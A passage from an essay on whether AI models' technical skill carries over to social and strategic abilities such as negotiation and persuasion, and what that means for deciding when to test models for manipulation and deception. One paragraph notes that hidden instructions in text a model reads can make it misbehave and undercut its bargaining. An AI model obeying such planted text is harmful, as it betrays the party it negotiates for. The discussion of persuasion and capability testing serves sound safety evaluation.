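A lag could also last for reasons unrelated to transfer. Toner lists several besides the difficulty of checking answers, including the need for context. A programmer can paste a code base into a prompt, but a colleague of Toner's who manages research grants has to know which guidance is out of date, who can approve an exception and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. None of this is intellectually very hard, but almost none of it is written down in one place.

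Another is that a negotiator faces somebody with a reason to trick it, while a research group is on the same side as the AI it uses. People can still get models to misbehave by hiding instructions in text the models read, and a seller who did this could cancel out much of a model's bargaining skill. Neither greater mathematical ability nor practice against opponents who use only honest arguments would necessarily help.

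Toner's examples are stronger evidence that models lag in useful work than that they lag in underlying skill. A model may negotiate excellently in a chat window and still be a poor choice to manage a company's suppliers.

### What a lag would mean for risk assessment

Suppose a developer uses a new model's technical scores to decide when it needs expensive tests for manipulation and deception. If skill in mathematics and code transfers weakly to social reasoning, those scores overstate the model's social and strategic threat. A model could solve research-level mathematics and still reveal its bargaining position in every negotiation. The developer would run some tests too early, which wastes money but does little harm.

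If skill transfers strongly from mathematics and code to social reasoning, a jump in technical scores is a useful early warning that social skills may have improved too. It would then be dangerous to assume that social skills lag behind and skip the tests for them.

When direct training on social tasks is cheap, developers can infer little about a model's social ability from its technical scores. A low social score can also go out of date very quickly, as it did for the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained. A sensible assessment would therefore test a model both on release and after a modest amount of social training. This matters most for models with public weights, since anyone with the money and skill can train them. A model's inclinations would still need separate tests, because models with similar strategic ability differ greatly in how willingly they cooperate.

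Even a reliable measure of skill at games would leave out much of what makes strategy dangerous or useful. A poker hand ends within minutes and has fixed rules and an exact score. Toner gives business strategy as an example of the opposite, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Longer games already seem harder for models. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI learns from experience, and reported that AI struggles to do so.

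Persuasion shows the same difference between immediate and lasting success. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again months later (a median of ten months for the policy conversations). Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. A developer training a model for lasting influence would have to wait months for each reward, which makes the task far less suitable for this kind of training than a conversation scored immediately.
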